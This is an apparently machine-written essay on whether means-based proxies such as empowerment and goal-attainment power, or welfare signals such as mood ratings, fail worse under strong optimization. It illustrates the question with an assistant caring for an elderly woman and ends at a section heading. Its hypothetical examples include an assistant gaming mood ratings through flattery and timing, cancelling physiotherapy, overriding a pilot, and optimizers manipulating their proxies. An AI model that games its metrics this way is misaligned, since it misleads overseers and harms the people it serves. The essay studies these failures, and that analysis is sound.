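# Whether means-based proxies or welfare measurements hold up better under strong optimization

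## What is being compared, and what does it mean for a measure to fail?

People who build an AI system to benefit someone must give it something to maximize, but a machine cannot observe welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. They therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of welfare. A means-based proxy measures what a person could do or obtain, using, for example, her wealth, her power or the number of options open to her. A welfare signal, such as a self-report, a satisfaction rating or measured affect (mood as detected by a camera or microphone), is meant to show how well she is doing. Either can mislead once a capable system strongly optimizes it.

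For example, a software agent with a budget and control of the household devices might look after an elderly woman who lives alone. The company that runs the agent could score it on how many of two hundred listed everyday activities she is able to do. Or the company could use the mood rating, from one to ten, that she gives when the agent asks each evening.

Suppose the company picks the list. The assistant opens a taxi account, fits a stairlift to the spare room, subscribes to eleven film services and enrols her in a catalogue of evening courses. The count goes from 60 to 140, and every entry is genuine. She could take a taxi to the coast, for example, but she doesn't, because cars hurt her hip and the friends she would have visited have died. She spends the afternoon at the same window as before.

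Now suppose the company picks the mood rating. The assistant finds that she gives higher ratings just after her favourite quiz programme, and higher still if it first remarks on how well the day has gone. Her average rises from 6 to 9, although nothing about her days has changed except when and how the assistant asks.

### From resources to a recorded score

Economists and philosophers have long studied the first step from money to a good life, in which resources become capabilities. *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the framework that the economist Amartya Sen pioneered. Capabilities are the things a person can do or be if she chooses, and functionings are the ones she has achieved. Resources become capabilities only under the right personal, social and environmental conditions, which are called "conversion factors". Sen compared two people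 with equal resources, one of whom is disabled. The disabled person has to spend much of her share on a wheelchair, and even then she can go only where a wheelchair can. The entry also describes a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no car. A capability need not turn into a functioning, since even a citizen who could easily vote may decide to stay at home.

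Adding what the person feels, what she tells others and what a computer stores gives a chain of six stages.

| Stage | In the woman's house | How the step to the next stage can break |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Her pension, the assistant's budget, the stairlift | The taxi has no room for her walking frame |
| Options | The activities she could really carry out | She does not want them, or never gets round to them |
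| Choices | What she does with her day | The outing is dull, or exhausts her |
| Experience | How the day feels to her | She forgets the bad morning, or is being polite |
| Report | The number she gives in the evening | The assistant logs only the good evenings |
| Recorded score | The figure in the company's database | |

Money is at the top of the chain, and the count of activities is one step down, along with the more technical measures of a person's options and power. Welfare is somewhere in the middle, around choices and experience, and the mood rating is near the bottom. A means-based proxy is therefore among the causes of welfare, and a welfare signal is among its effects. When an assistant supplies a cause, it relies on all the later steps to carry the gain forward. It may be able to raise an effect, such as the rating, without the earlier steps, because a rating has other causes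 besides how the woman is doing.

The unused taxi account is a conversion failure because the person's means really increase but her welfare does not. The well-timed question raises the recorded score without raising what the score is supposed to measure, which is a measurement failure.

Means-based proxies and welfare measurements can fail in the same way, because a count of options is also a record, and records can be wrong. The assistant might list a bus route that the council has cancelled, or tick "can video-call her sister" because there is a tablet in the drawer, though she cannot read its screen. More refined scores can be wrong because of errors in their models. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes goal-attainment power, which scores how reliably a person, modelled as fallible, could reach many possible goals. Its attraction is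 that the system doesn't need to know what she actually wants, but it does need a model of how the world works and a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal. If the second model overrates her skill with touch screens, every new app raises her computed power without changing her real power.

So the means-based score can fail in both ways, while the mood rating, which doesn't measure her means, can fail only through mismeasurement. This does not settle which is safer. There are few steps between an option and its entry on a list, and a visitor can check much of that process by trying the stairlift and ringing the taxi firm, whereas nobody can check a mood that way. The two kinds of proxy differ in degree, depending on how much of the risk lies in the recording and how much in the conversion.

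### What counts as her life going better

Whether a case counts as a failure depends on what welfare is. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the standard division into three theories from Derek Parfit's 1984 book. (*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, but these three theories are enough to show how verdicts differ.) Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the satisfaction of what the person wants. Objective-list theorists name goods, such as friendship or knowledge, that benefit her for reasons other than pleasure or desire. Suppose the assistant fills the woman's days with old films and flattery, and she truly feels better. A hedonist would say that the higher rating is accurate and nothing has failed. A desire theorist would object that she wanted to see her sister,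 and an objective-list theorist would object that she has lost her friends. The classic test of this disagreement is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives a person any experiences she likes while she is unaware of being plugged in. Desire theories face their own hard case in Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy. An assistant that creates wants and then satisfies them would score very well on a simple count of satisfied desires.

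The encyclopedia's entry notes that a list theorist may put autonomy on the list, and Sen's followers give the freedom to achieve well-being moral weight of its own. On such a view, the eighty new activities may be worth something to the woman even if she never does them, and the conversion failure is smaller than it looked. Some failure remains because much of what a count includes is trivial. The stock example in the literature on capabilities is the freedom to choose between two equally effective and sustainable brands of washing liquid.

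Under all three theories, a measure of welfare at one moment can misrepresent welfare over a longer period. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models should have a mode that companies optimize for long-term well-being rather than for approval of the next reply, because immediate satisfaction is an incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy. A woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker can enjoy a cigarette while despising the habit. The elderly woman's evening may get a 4 after a hard physiotherapy session, so an assistant that maximizes the rating would learn to cancel the sessions, even though they are what keeps her walking next year.

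### Goodhart's law and optimization pressure

Both failures are instances of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

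*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimization, and distinguishes four mechanisms. All four can operate in the woman's house.

The mildest mechanism, which they call regressional, requires only noise. If each evening's rating is her true mood plus random error, the highest-rated evenings will tend to be those with positive errors, and whatever the assistant did on those days will look better than it was. The extremal mechanism occurs when high scores fall outside the range where anyone has checked the proxy. Going from three possible outings to ten may well have helped people like her, but nobody has observed how a pensioner fares with four thousand.

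In the causal mechanism, an intervention raises the measure without acting through the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes the grades, which adds nothing to anyone's learning. The well-timed question is a milder example. The adversarial mechanism involves another agent with its own aims. A film company that learns how the list works, for instance, might split one subscription into forty "activities". The agent can also be the AI system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained against a learned stand-in for a better judge, uses "adversarial" only for a system that actively manipulates its proxy. The models in that study were too weak to do this, and the paper warns that the trends it measured might break down once stronger models can.

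How much this matters depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for high-scoring actions and how far the search takes it from ordinary behaviour. An assistant that tries three bedtime routines and keeps the best applies little pressure, while one that simulates a million ways of talking to the woman applies a lot. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows the effect of a wide search in a toy recommender system. A simulated user has a fixed underlying taste, but her current preference drifts towards whatever she has already seen, and the measure used to choose an algorithm underestimates the drift. Across candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. But when the researchers drew 100,000 candidates and picked the one that scored highest on the measure, it scored 61,099 on the measure and only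 986 on the goal. The best candidate would have scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a strong correlation across ordinary candidates gives little assurance about the winner of a large search.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define "ordinary" behaviour as a base policy, the one under which someone checked a proxy and found that it tracked the goal. A quantity is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. A proxy fails when a system optimized for it does worse on the true goal than the base policy did, a failure they call reward hacking.

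Two of their simulations resemble the woman's two cases. In the first, a few self-driving cars influenced the traffic around them, and their proxy was average speed, which goes with short journeys when people drive as usual. The optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps never got anywhere. The true score, negative total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 under human-like driving to about −57,380. This is close to a conversion failure, because the speed gain was real but didn't benefit commuters as a whole. The second is a measurement failure. A robot meant to water tomatoes also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appeared to be watered, and its true score fell from 5.86 to 2.35.

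### Three senses of "easier to bound"

A bound is a limit, guaranteed under stated assumptions, on how much welfare a person loses when a system optimizes the proxy. The claim that one failure is easier to bound than the other could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim may be about the worst case. If the assistant may add to the woman's options but may not remove any or touch her savings, the worst outcome is perhaps a cluttered house and some tiring decisions. If the company rewards only a high rating, the worst outcome includes a sedated woman who says "ten" every night. Much of this difference comes from the restriction, though. An assistant that was free to sell her house to buy options could also do serious damage while pursuing the means-based score. A proxy that is right on average doesn't limit how bad the outcome can get, either. El-Mhamdi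 and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal, and harder optimization still makes the goal worse without limit.

A second meaning of failure concerns how fast the loss grows as the optimizer gets stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. The eleventh film subscription is only useless, but an eleventh hour of flattery a day is harmful if it crowds out her sister's visits. Two proxies might have equally bad worst cases, but a system optimizing one might reach that point after comparing a hundred plans, while a system optimizing the other might have to compare a billion. A company that knows roughly how capable its assistant is would care more about that difference than about the worst case.

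The remaining sense of failure is practical and concerns whether somebody can notice the loss and reverse it. Means-based scores often have an advantage here, because the woman's daughter can see that a stairlift is idle and can cancel a taxi account by telephone. When a welfare rating goes wrong, it reads 9 when it should have revealed the loss. Asking the woman more searching questions may not help, since Sen documented that people living in deprivation tend to cope by lowering their expectations, and an assistant could cause her to do the same. But means-based scores don't always give early warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal mechanism as a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, which makes it hard to predict from a run of good results. Anderson and colleagues also point out that long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe at scale.

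These senses can lead to opposite conclusions about a single case. If the assistant takes over the woman's shopping, then her cooking, then her telephone calls, she may lose very little in any one month, but by the time her daughter notices, she may be unable to manage without it. A bug that logs every rating as a ten sends the score to its maximum overnight, but one software update fixes it.

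## Why expect more means to bring more welfare?

Neither the elderly woman nor her assistant knows what she will want next month, which is the main reason for scoring the assistant on her means. A working telephone and some money in the bank will help whether she turns out to want company, a better hearing aid or a quieter flat. If the same few means serve most of the things a person might want, an assistant can do her some good before it knows anything about her tastes.

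### Similar means for different goals

Jacob Cannell makes an ambitious version of this argument in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on building safe AI. He starts from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to own a football club both have reason to stay healthy, learn a lot and get rich.

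Cannell traces the idea to two papers. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) applied an early version to AI. In that field people usually treat it as a warning, since a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to gather power. Three years earlier, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues had proposed much the same principle for living things. More sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to go, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money gives a person more options. Klyubin's group called the common factor empowerment and defined it mathematically.

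Cannell proposes that an AI system should do for people what a selfish system would do for itself. He assumes that plans for nearly all final goals look alike if the planner looks far enough ahead. He also assumes that a capable system will find it useful to estimate how much control an agent has over the future, and that it will have models of other agents as well as of itself. If these premises are true, he argues, a selfish system and an altruistic one differ only in whose control they maximize. The altruistic system may still need to understand people to predict them, but its objective does not have to contain a detailed model of their values.

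The premises about estimating control and modelling others suggest that a system could empower a person, but they don't show that this would be good for her. The case for welfare rests on instrumental convergence, which describes what agents do on their own behalf. Someone who saves for a trip eventually buys the ticket, because saving and spending are parts of the same plan. An assistant that only increases a person's means carries out the first part of such a plan and leaves the second to her.

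Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in a comment on the essay. He wrote that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long view favours saving over spending. He suggested giving the system a person's own degree of impatience, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The second suggestion is a large concession in the woman's case, because much of what she cares about will happen soon, and the assistant would have to learn what she values for that part.

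They also disagreed about where human values come from. Cannell holds that curiosity, the desire for status and even fun evolved largely because they lead to empowerment. Byrnes answered that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, whatever the evolutionary reason, so a system that pursued only empowerment would aim for different things than people want. Cannell replied that he was not saying people consciously value fun as a means, only that evolved creatures act as if they were maximizing empowerment. But this doesn't answer the objection, because explaining why people enjoy an evening of cards doesn't show that the advantages it once brought could replace the enjoyment.

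Cannell responded to the Goodhart's law objection by arguing that empowerment is by construction the proxy on which plans for most reasonable goals converge, and that it fits them better as the planning horizon lengthens. Byrnes objected that the values which deviate most from empowerment are the ones that decide what kind of future people get. He also imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday or brainwashing that person into being hungrier for power, after which the person would gather more resources himself for the rest of his life. Byrnes could not see how an empowerment formula would favour the first option. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would find it more effective to create the wealth itself. That makes the brainwashing unnecessary, but it does not explain why the formula would count brainwashing as a loss.

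Others besides Cannell have hoped to help people without learning their goals. *AvE* (2020) had already proposed training assistants to increase a person's control over her environment, partly because inferring her goal can fail when the model of her is wrong. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models, again without trying to infer the user's goal.

### The value of a menu

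Economists have proved a narrower version of the argument. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled people who first choose a menu of options and later pick one. A person has a preference for flexibility if she ranks every menu at least as high as any smaller menu contained in it. Kreps gave conditions under which someone with such preferences behaves as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes.

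To write this as a formula, let u be a goal she might turn out to have, let p(u) be its probability, and let u(x) be what option x is worth to her if she has that goal. If she will always choose the best option for the goal she then has, a menu S is worth

V(S) = Σ p(u) · max u(x),

where the maximum runs over the options x in S and the sum runs over the possible goals. Sadowski writes Kreps's representation in nearly this form.

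Suppose the woman wants company on 40 per cent of afternoons and quiet on the other 60 per cent, and that three options are worth the following to her.

| Option | Worth if she wants company | Worth if she wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded novel at home | 2 | 8 |
| A lift to her sister's house | 9 | 1 |
| The lunch club | 6 | 5 |

If she has only the novel, her menu is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6. The lift alone is worth 4.2. If she has both, she takes the lift when she wants company and stays in with the novel when she doesn't, so the menu is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.4. The pair is worth more than either option alone, which Kreps's model allows. To a person with one fixed taste, a pair would be worth only as much as its better member.

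When the assistant adds the lunch club, V stays at 8.4, because the club is never her best choice. V could not have fallen whatever numbers were in the club's row. Adding an option never makes the best available option worse for any goal, so it cannot lower the average over goals either. This is true whichever goals are likely and whatever she gets from each option, so even an assistant that knows nothing about her can be sure that an addition will not lower V. To that extent, the formula supports Cannell.

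An assistant that knows nothing about her tastes can't tell from this how large the gain will be. If she has the novel and the assistant can afford one more option, the lift adds 2.8 and the lunch club adds 1.6. The assistant needs to know something about her tastes to pick the lift, and even more to avoid spending the money on a thousandth option that adds nothing.

### What the guarantee requires

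The formula assumes that she always picks the best option, which nobody does. A weaker assumption still gives a useful bound. Suppose that, whatever her goal, she picks an option worth at most ε less to her than the best one on the menu. Then her expected welfare W(S) is at least V(S) − ε, because her average shortfall is also at most ε.

The same reasoning limits the harm from additions. If the assistant extends menu S to a longer menu T and removes nothing, then

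W(T) ≥ V(T) − ε ≥ V(S) − ε ≥ W(S) − ε.

So she can lose at most ε, however hard the assistant searches for things to add. Few proxies come with such a guarantee, but it holds only if ε describes her choices from the longer menu. If she picks well from three options and badly from two hundred, the ε measured on three doesn't apply to two hundred.

In the example, suppose she chooses perfectly between the novel and the lift, so her welfare is 8.4. The assistant then adds the lunch club at the top of the list. On days when she wants company, she takes the first sociable option she sees, so she gets 6 when she could have had 9. Her welfare falls to 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, although V has not changed. Adding the option lowered her welfare by 1.2, which is within the bound because ε is now 3.

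The assistant may not learn of this from her preferences among menus. Ahn and Sarver combine a person's choice of a menu with her later choices from it to characterize when the tastes she anticipates match those behind her later choices, and when she completely overlooks some of those tastes. If the woman tells the assistant in January which outings she would like to have available, she may fail to account for a mood that will be common by March.

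Some people also have good reasons to want fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to a person who sometimes prefers commitment. The woman might ask the assistant not to keep sherry in the house because she knows she will drink it at ten in the evening. At that hour the sherry may be what she most wants, so if u records only her wants at the moment of choice, V will not fall when the assistant buys a bottle. The bound applies to her welfare only if u measures how well her life goes.

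Finally, the assistant must not remove any options. This condition is easy to break by accident, because money spent on one option is no longer available for others, and a stairlift takes up part of the staircase. Counting options does not show whether the condition has been met. Suppose the assistant cancels the lift to her sister's house and uses the money for the lunch club and a bingo hall, which is worth 5 when she wants company and 2 when she wants quiet. She now has three options instead of two, but V has fallen from 8.4 to 7.2. The guarantee applies only when one menu contains the other, and neither of these does. A system that maximizes the count will make such swaps whenever two cheap options cost less than one good one.

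### Empowerment as channel capacity

The technical definition of empowerment comes from information theory. Engineers measure a communication channel by its capacity, the largest amount of information that a sender could get through it. Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as the message and what the agent later observes as the received signal. Later authors usually take the future state of the world in place of the observations. For a person with actions A and later states S′, empowerment is

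max I(A; S′), with I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know her action. Their difference, the mutual information, measures how much her action determines the later state. The maximum is over all the probability distributions she could use to choose her action.

If the woman can bring about any one of k different outcomes with certainty, no uncertainty about the outcome remains once her action is known, and H(S′) is largest when she picks each outcome equally often. Her empowerment is then log₂ k bits. Two outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2, and each further doubling adds 1. Ten buttons that all switch on the same lamp give 0 bits. If she could reliably pick any one of her listed activities, the rise from 60 to 140 would add about 1.2 bits.

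Cannell explains why later authors measured an agent's control over states instead of its control over observations. An agent that maximizes control over its own observations can do well by standing in front of a mirror, since every movement changes what it sees. In a text-only world, it could do as well by using a command that echoes its input. Measuring states largely removes that trick. But channel capacity is still calculated as if the agent could produce any sequence of actions. Some sequence of keystrokes would give whoever typed it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation would count that wealth as already within everyone's reach. It would also count the woman's tablet as fully usable even though she has forgotten the password, because she could in principle type the right characters.

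The definition also contains nothing corresponding to u. The novel and the lift give her 1 bit of empowerment, while the novel, the lunch club and the bingo hall give her log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the assistant makes the swap, her empowerment rises by more than half while V falls.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham designed goal-attainment power to deal with the missing goals and the impossible keystrokes. They represent a goal as a set of states of the world in which the goal counts as achieved. For every goal g and every state s they define a capability C(s, g), which is calculated backwards from the end:

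- C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies the goal.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is an end state that does not satisfy it.
- Otherwise C(s, g) is γ times the expected value of C in the next state, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The expectation in the last line depends on how the world works, how the AI system and other people behave, and how this person would behave if she were pursuing g. It gives a discounted probability that she achieves g.

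Suppose the goal is being at her sister's house. She orders the taxi successfully with probability 0.8 and, once it is at the door, gets in and arrives with probability 0.9. If either step fails, she ends the day at home. Let γ be 0.95. With the taxi at the door, her capability is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. One step earlier, in her armchair, it is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.855, or about 0.65.

Her power in state s then combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

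Power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and expresses a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, illustrate this by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The first choice contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum. The second has four possible outcomes, each reachable with probability one half, so it contributes 4 × (1/2)^ζ. With ζ = 1 that would also be 2, and the two choices would score the same. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, it is 1, so the coin tosses score 0 bits and the certain outcomes score 1 bit.

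Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from axioms. They require the score to treat all goals alike, rise with every capability and ignore unreachable goals. They also require that goals served equally well in two situations not affect the comparison between them. Together, these requirements make the score a function of a sum over goals. The preference for reliability and a requirement that equal delays leave rankings unchanged make each term a power function with an exponent above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that total power across two unconnected parts of life be the sum of the power in each. The axioms leave several forms open for the recursion for C, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

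If she can attain each of k goals with certainty, the score is log₂ k bits, the same as channel capacity. They also prove that goal-attainment power is at least as large as channel capacity in a one-step choice where ζ = 1, every outcome counts as a separate goal and the person is perfectly rational. The inequality can fail if she makes mistakes, because these lower her goal-attainment power but not the channel capacity.

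That sensitivity is the reason for modelling her as fallible. If she always chose perfectly, the score, like V, would treat every addition to a menu as harmless. Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume that a person sometimes follows habit and otherwise chooses noisily, with better options more likely but none certain. If a long menu makes the woman more likely to press the wrong button, her capability falls for every goal on it, so a system that maximized the score would at some point stop lengthening the menu. The model also assumes that the person expects the worst action the AI system has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this assumption to give the system a reason to make binding promises, not for realism.

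Goal-attainment power is closely related to Kreps's formula. Suppose every goal is equally likely, achieving it is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, and ζ = 1. The sum inside the logarithm, divided by the number of goals, is then the woman's expected discounted success, which is W(S) for a fallible chooser. The score accounts for her mistakes but replaces her actual tastes with a uniform distribution, so being at her sister's house has the same weight as being at the bus depot.

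Heitzig and Potham accept this because they think a person's real goals can change and cannot be fully identified from her behaviour. They mention a compromise in which the system starts with no view of her goals and gradually learns weights for them. They also warn that training could produce "convenient" errors in the model of human behaviour. Overrating the woman's skill with touch screens would be such an error.

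### Effective empowerment and its link to reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) changes the definition in another way. Its measure, effective empowerment, depends on how a person actually acts, whereas channel capacity depends on the most influential way she could act. At each moment, it takes the mutual information between her current action and a state some random number of steps in the future, given how she and the assistant currently behave. It then sums these amounts over time, discounting later ones by a factor γ, which also sets how far ahead the future state tends to be.

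An option that she never uses, such as the taxi account, adds nothing to this score. That removes one obvious kind of conversion failure, but a settled routine also scores 0 bits, even if she listens to the novel every afternoon because she loves it. In the earlier example, she takes the lift on 40 per cent of afternoons and listens to the novel on the other 60 per cent, which gives 0.97 bits for a single choice. After the assistant swaps the lift for the lunch club and the bingo hall, she goes to the club on the same 40 per cent of afternoons. The score is still 0.97 bits, although her expected welfare has fallen from 8.4 to 7.2.

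Myers and Ellis's group also state a theorem that links effective empowerment to reward, and describe it as the first formal link of its kind to their knowledge. Call effective empowerment E, and let J be the average reward that the person obtains, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem states that, when γ is close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) · √E,

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. Effective empowerment therefore puts a floor under average reward.

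The result depends on several assumptions. The person chooses noisily according to a reward function, with the probability of an action growing exponentially in β times its value. Her possible reward functions are spread uniformly, so no state of the world is more likely than another to be one she wants. The paper notes that the objective would need a correction for other distributions. Every state must be reachable from the start under some behaviour by her and the assistant. γ must be close to 1, which means the score counts outcomes very far ahead. J is an average over all the reward functions she might have had, so it does not measure the reward she gets from the goals she actually has.

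The proof first argues that, over a long horizon, the person's actions can carry no more information about future states than they carry about her reward function. It then uses a lemma on noisy choice to limit the information about the reward function, but this step looks insecure. For values between 0 and 1, the lemma gives a limit of (β/e)², whereas the proof multiplies β/e by the average advantage of her choices over random ones before squaring, which does not follow from the lemma. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and β = 1. The person picks the good action about 73 per cent of the time, and her choice carries 0.11 nats of information about which one it is, but the proof's formula would allow only 0.007. The published argument therefore needs a repair here, though the example doesn't show that the theorem is false, since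 it leaves out the long horizon and the uniform distribution of rewards.

Even if the theorem holds as stated, it only sets a floor under reward and doesn't guarantee that more empowerment brings more of it. With β = 10, raising E from 1 to 4 raises the floor under J from about 0.27 to about 0.54, but J itself could still fall from 0.9 to 0.6. For the same E, the floor is lower when β is higher, so the guarantee is weakest for people who choose most reliably. And because J is an average over randomly drawn goals, it can rise even if the woman can no longer make the one journey she cared about, to see her sister.

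## How can means grow while welfare does not?

Adding options to a menu can do only limited harm, but an assistant with a fixed budget has to remove some options to add others. Suppose the woman has four good, reliable ways to spend an afternoon: seeing her sister, playing cards with a neighbour, going to the lunch club and listening to a novel. They give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. The assistant then drops all four and spends the money on a lamp with 64 colours. She can now bring about any of 64 outcomes, so her empowerment has tripled to 6 bits, even though she no longer has a good way to spend an afternoon.

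### Trivial options in place of valued ones

Trivial options are easy to add, partly because independent choices multiply. Six ordinary two-way switches have 2⁶ = 64 combined settings, so an electrician could install 6 bits in a morning. If the switches cost nothing, the assistant would have no reason to take anything away, since four activities combined with 64 settings would give her 8 bits. The assistant gains from swapping activities for switches only when they compete for the same money, time or space. Here they do, because the money for a few weeks of taxis to her sister's house would buy the lamp.

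Cannell's argument about long horizons is one reply. The colour of a lamp this afternoon makes almost no difference to the state of the world next year, so a score based on effects a year later would give it almost no weight but would still count better health or a larger pension. This removes many trivial options. But an afternoon of cards, like much of what an old woman enjoys, also has little effect on the next year, so the score would give it little weight too.

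Goal-attainment power has the same weakness if the list of goals is poor. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, which distorts the total. They suggest taking the list from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have, which requires statistics about people but no data on this particular woman. Such a list would probably leave out most lamp colours, but it could not show how much she cares about her sister. They also describe a version that needs no list because every possible state of the world is a goal. The result then depends on how finely the system's model of the world divides up those states. If the model distinguishes 64 colours of light but has only one entry for "sister is visiting", the lamp again adds more to the total than the sister's visit.

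### Saving without ever spending

Suppose a woman has £2,000 and could buy any one of eight things she is considering, which gives her 3 bits of choice. A week by the sea would cost £1,500 and leave her able to afford only two of the others, or 1 bit. An assistant that maximizes what she could still buy will advise against the holiday, and it will give the same advice next month because the calculation will be the same.

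Charlie Steiner raised this problem before Byrnes did, in a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Later in the discussion, Cannell conceded more than he had conceded to Byrnes. He wrote that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, beyond some reasonable cutoff, and that this was why the title said "almost".

Matching the score to the woman's own impatience, as Cannell first suggested, would not be enough by itself. The score would give less weight to the options she would lose next year, so the holiday would lower it less, but the holiday would still not raise it. Her eventual death does not help either, because if the assistant adds up her options month by month until then, the total is highest when she keeps the money to the end. Spending raises the score only if it opens up other options.

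Cannell thinks that spending money on enjoyment often turns it into other kinds of power. He argued that someone who pays for an evening with friends turns financial power into social power, and that a tourist who goes down in a submarine comes back with knowledge and a good story. He acknowledged exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone. By this accounting, a week by the sea is worthwhile if the visitor comes home with new friends or something to talk about. If she simply enjoys the week and forgets it, her score falls, because she has spent the money and gained no other means.

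The critics cited *AvE*, which describes an assistant built to help people land a simulated spacecraft. When empowerment had too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. He argued that landing would be the empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do after landing. His critic answered that the designer would then have to choose a time horizon, and that an assistant would hover if the horizon was short and save endlessly if it was very long.

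Cannell's essay describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which the result also depended on the horizon. With a long horizon, their assistant moved aside so that another agent could go down a maze tunnel to a large reward, but with a shorter horizon it blocked the agent's path, because an agent in a tunnel has few choices.

Goal-attainment power gives an assistant more reason to let her spend. Her capability for the goal "a week by the sea" depends on how the assistant will behave, and would be zero if it never released the money. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect their system to obey eventually. They also expect it to ask for confirmation, because she may have given the order by mistake and because, if the action is irreversible, she keeps the power to decide for as long as the system waits.

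Their Proposition 8 calculates how many times the system would ask a person to confirm what she wants. She wants either A or B, gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time, and starts again if her answers conflict. With ε = 10 per cent and a discount factor of 0.99, acting on her first answer gives her a capability of 0.89 for whichever she wants. One request for confirmation raises this to 0.96. The system stops there because a second request would lower her capability slightly, as the extra delay would outweigh the gain in accuracy. The calculation assumes a system that cares only about her power at the present moment, so it leaves out what she gains by staying undecided. A more patient system might ask about the holiday several more times.

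### More options than she can handle

An assistant that maximizes channel capacity should offer as many options as it can, because the definition takes no account of mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show in their Proposition 7 that their own score has a best menu size. They suppose that each of k options achieves a different goal, and that the person picks the one she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

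where β measures how reliably she chooses. As k grows, this probability falls for every goal. Her power is log₂ of k times the probability raised to the power ζ, the preference for reliability, and it is highest at

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Goal-attainment power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
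| 4 | 87% | 1.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 64 | 24% | 1.9 bits | 6.0 bits |

The limit comes from the preference for reliability as much as from the mistakes. With ζ = 1, the formula gives no finite limit, and power keeps rising slowly however long the menu gets, because there are more things she might get even though she gets what she wants less often.

A menu of 19 options gives her the most power but may still be bad for her. If she cares about only four of them, the other 15 are distractions, and her chance of getting what she wants falls from 87 to 53 per cent while her power score rises. Allowing for mistakes also doesn't prevent the swap for the lamp, because in the table 64 colours that she can hardly control score 1.9 bits and four good afternoons score 1.6.

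A sensible assistant would sort the menu, using headings or putting her usual choices first. That would make a long menu easier to use than the formula implies, because the formula treats every wrong option as equally tempting. Heitzig and Potham sketch something similar for a system that can give a person only a few buttons. The system divides her possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and works out the best behaviour for each group. It then moves each goal to the button that serves it best, and repeats both steps until little changes. This could make the assistant much easier to use. But because all goals count equally, a large group of similar goals she doesn't care about is more likely to get a button than a single goal she does care about.

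### Options she would rather close

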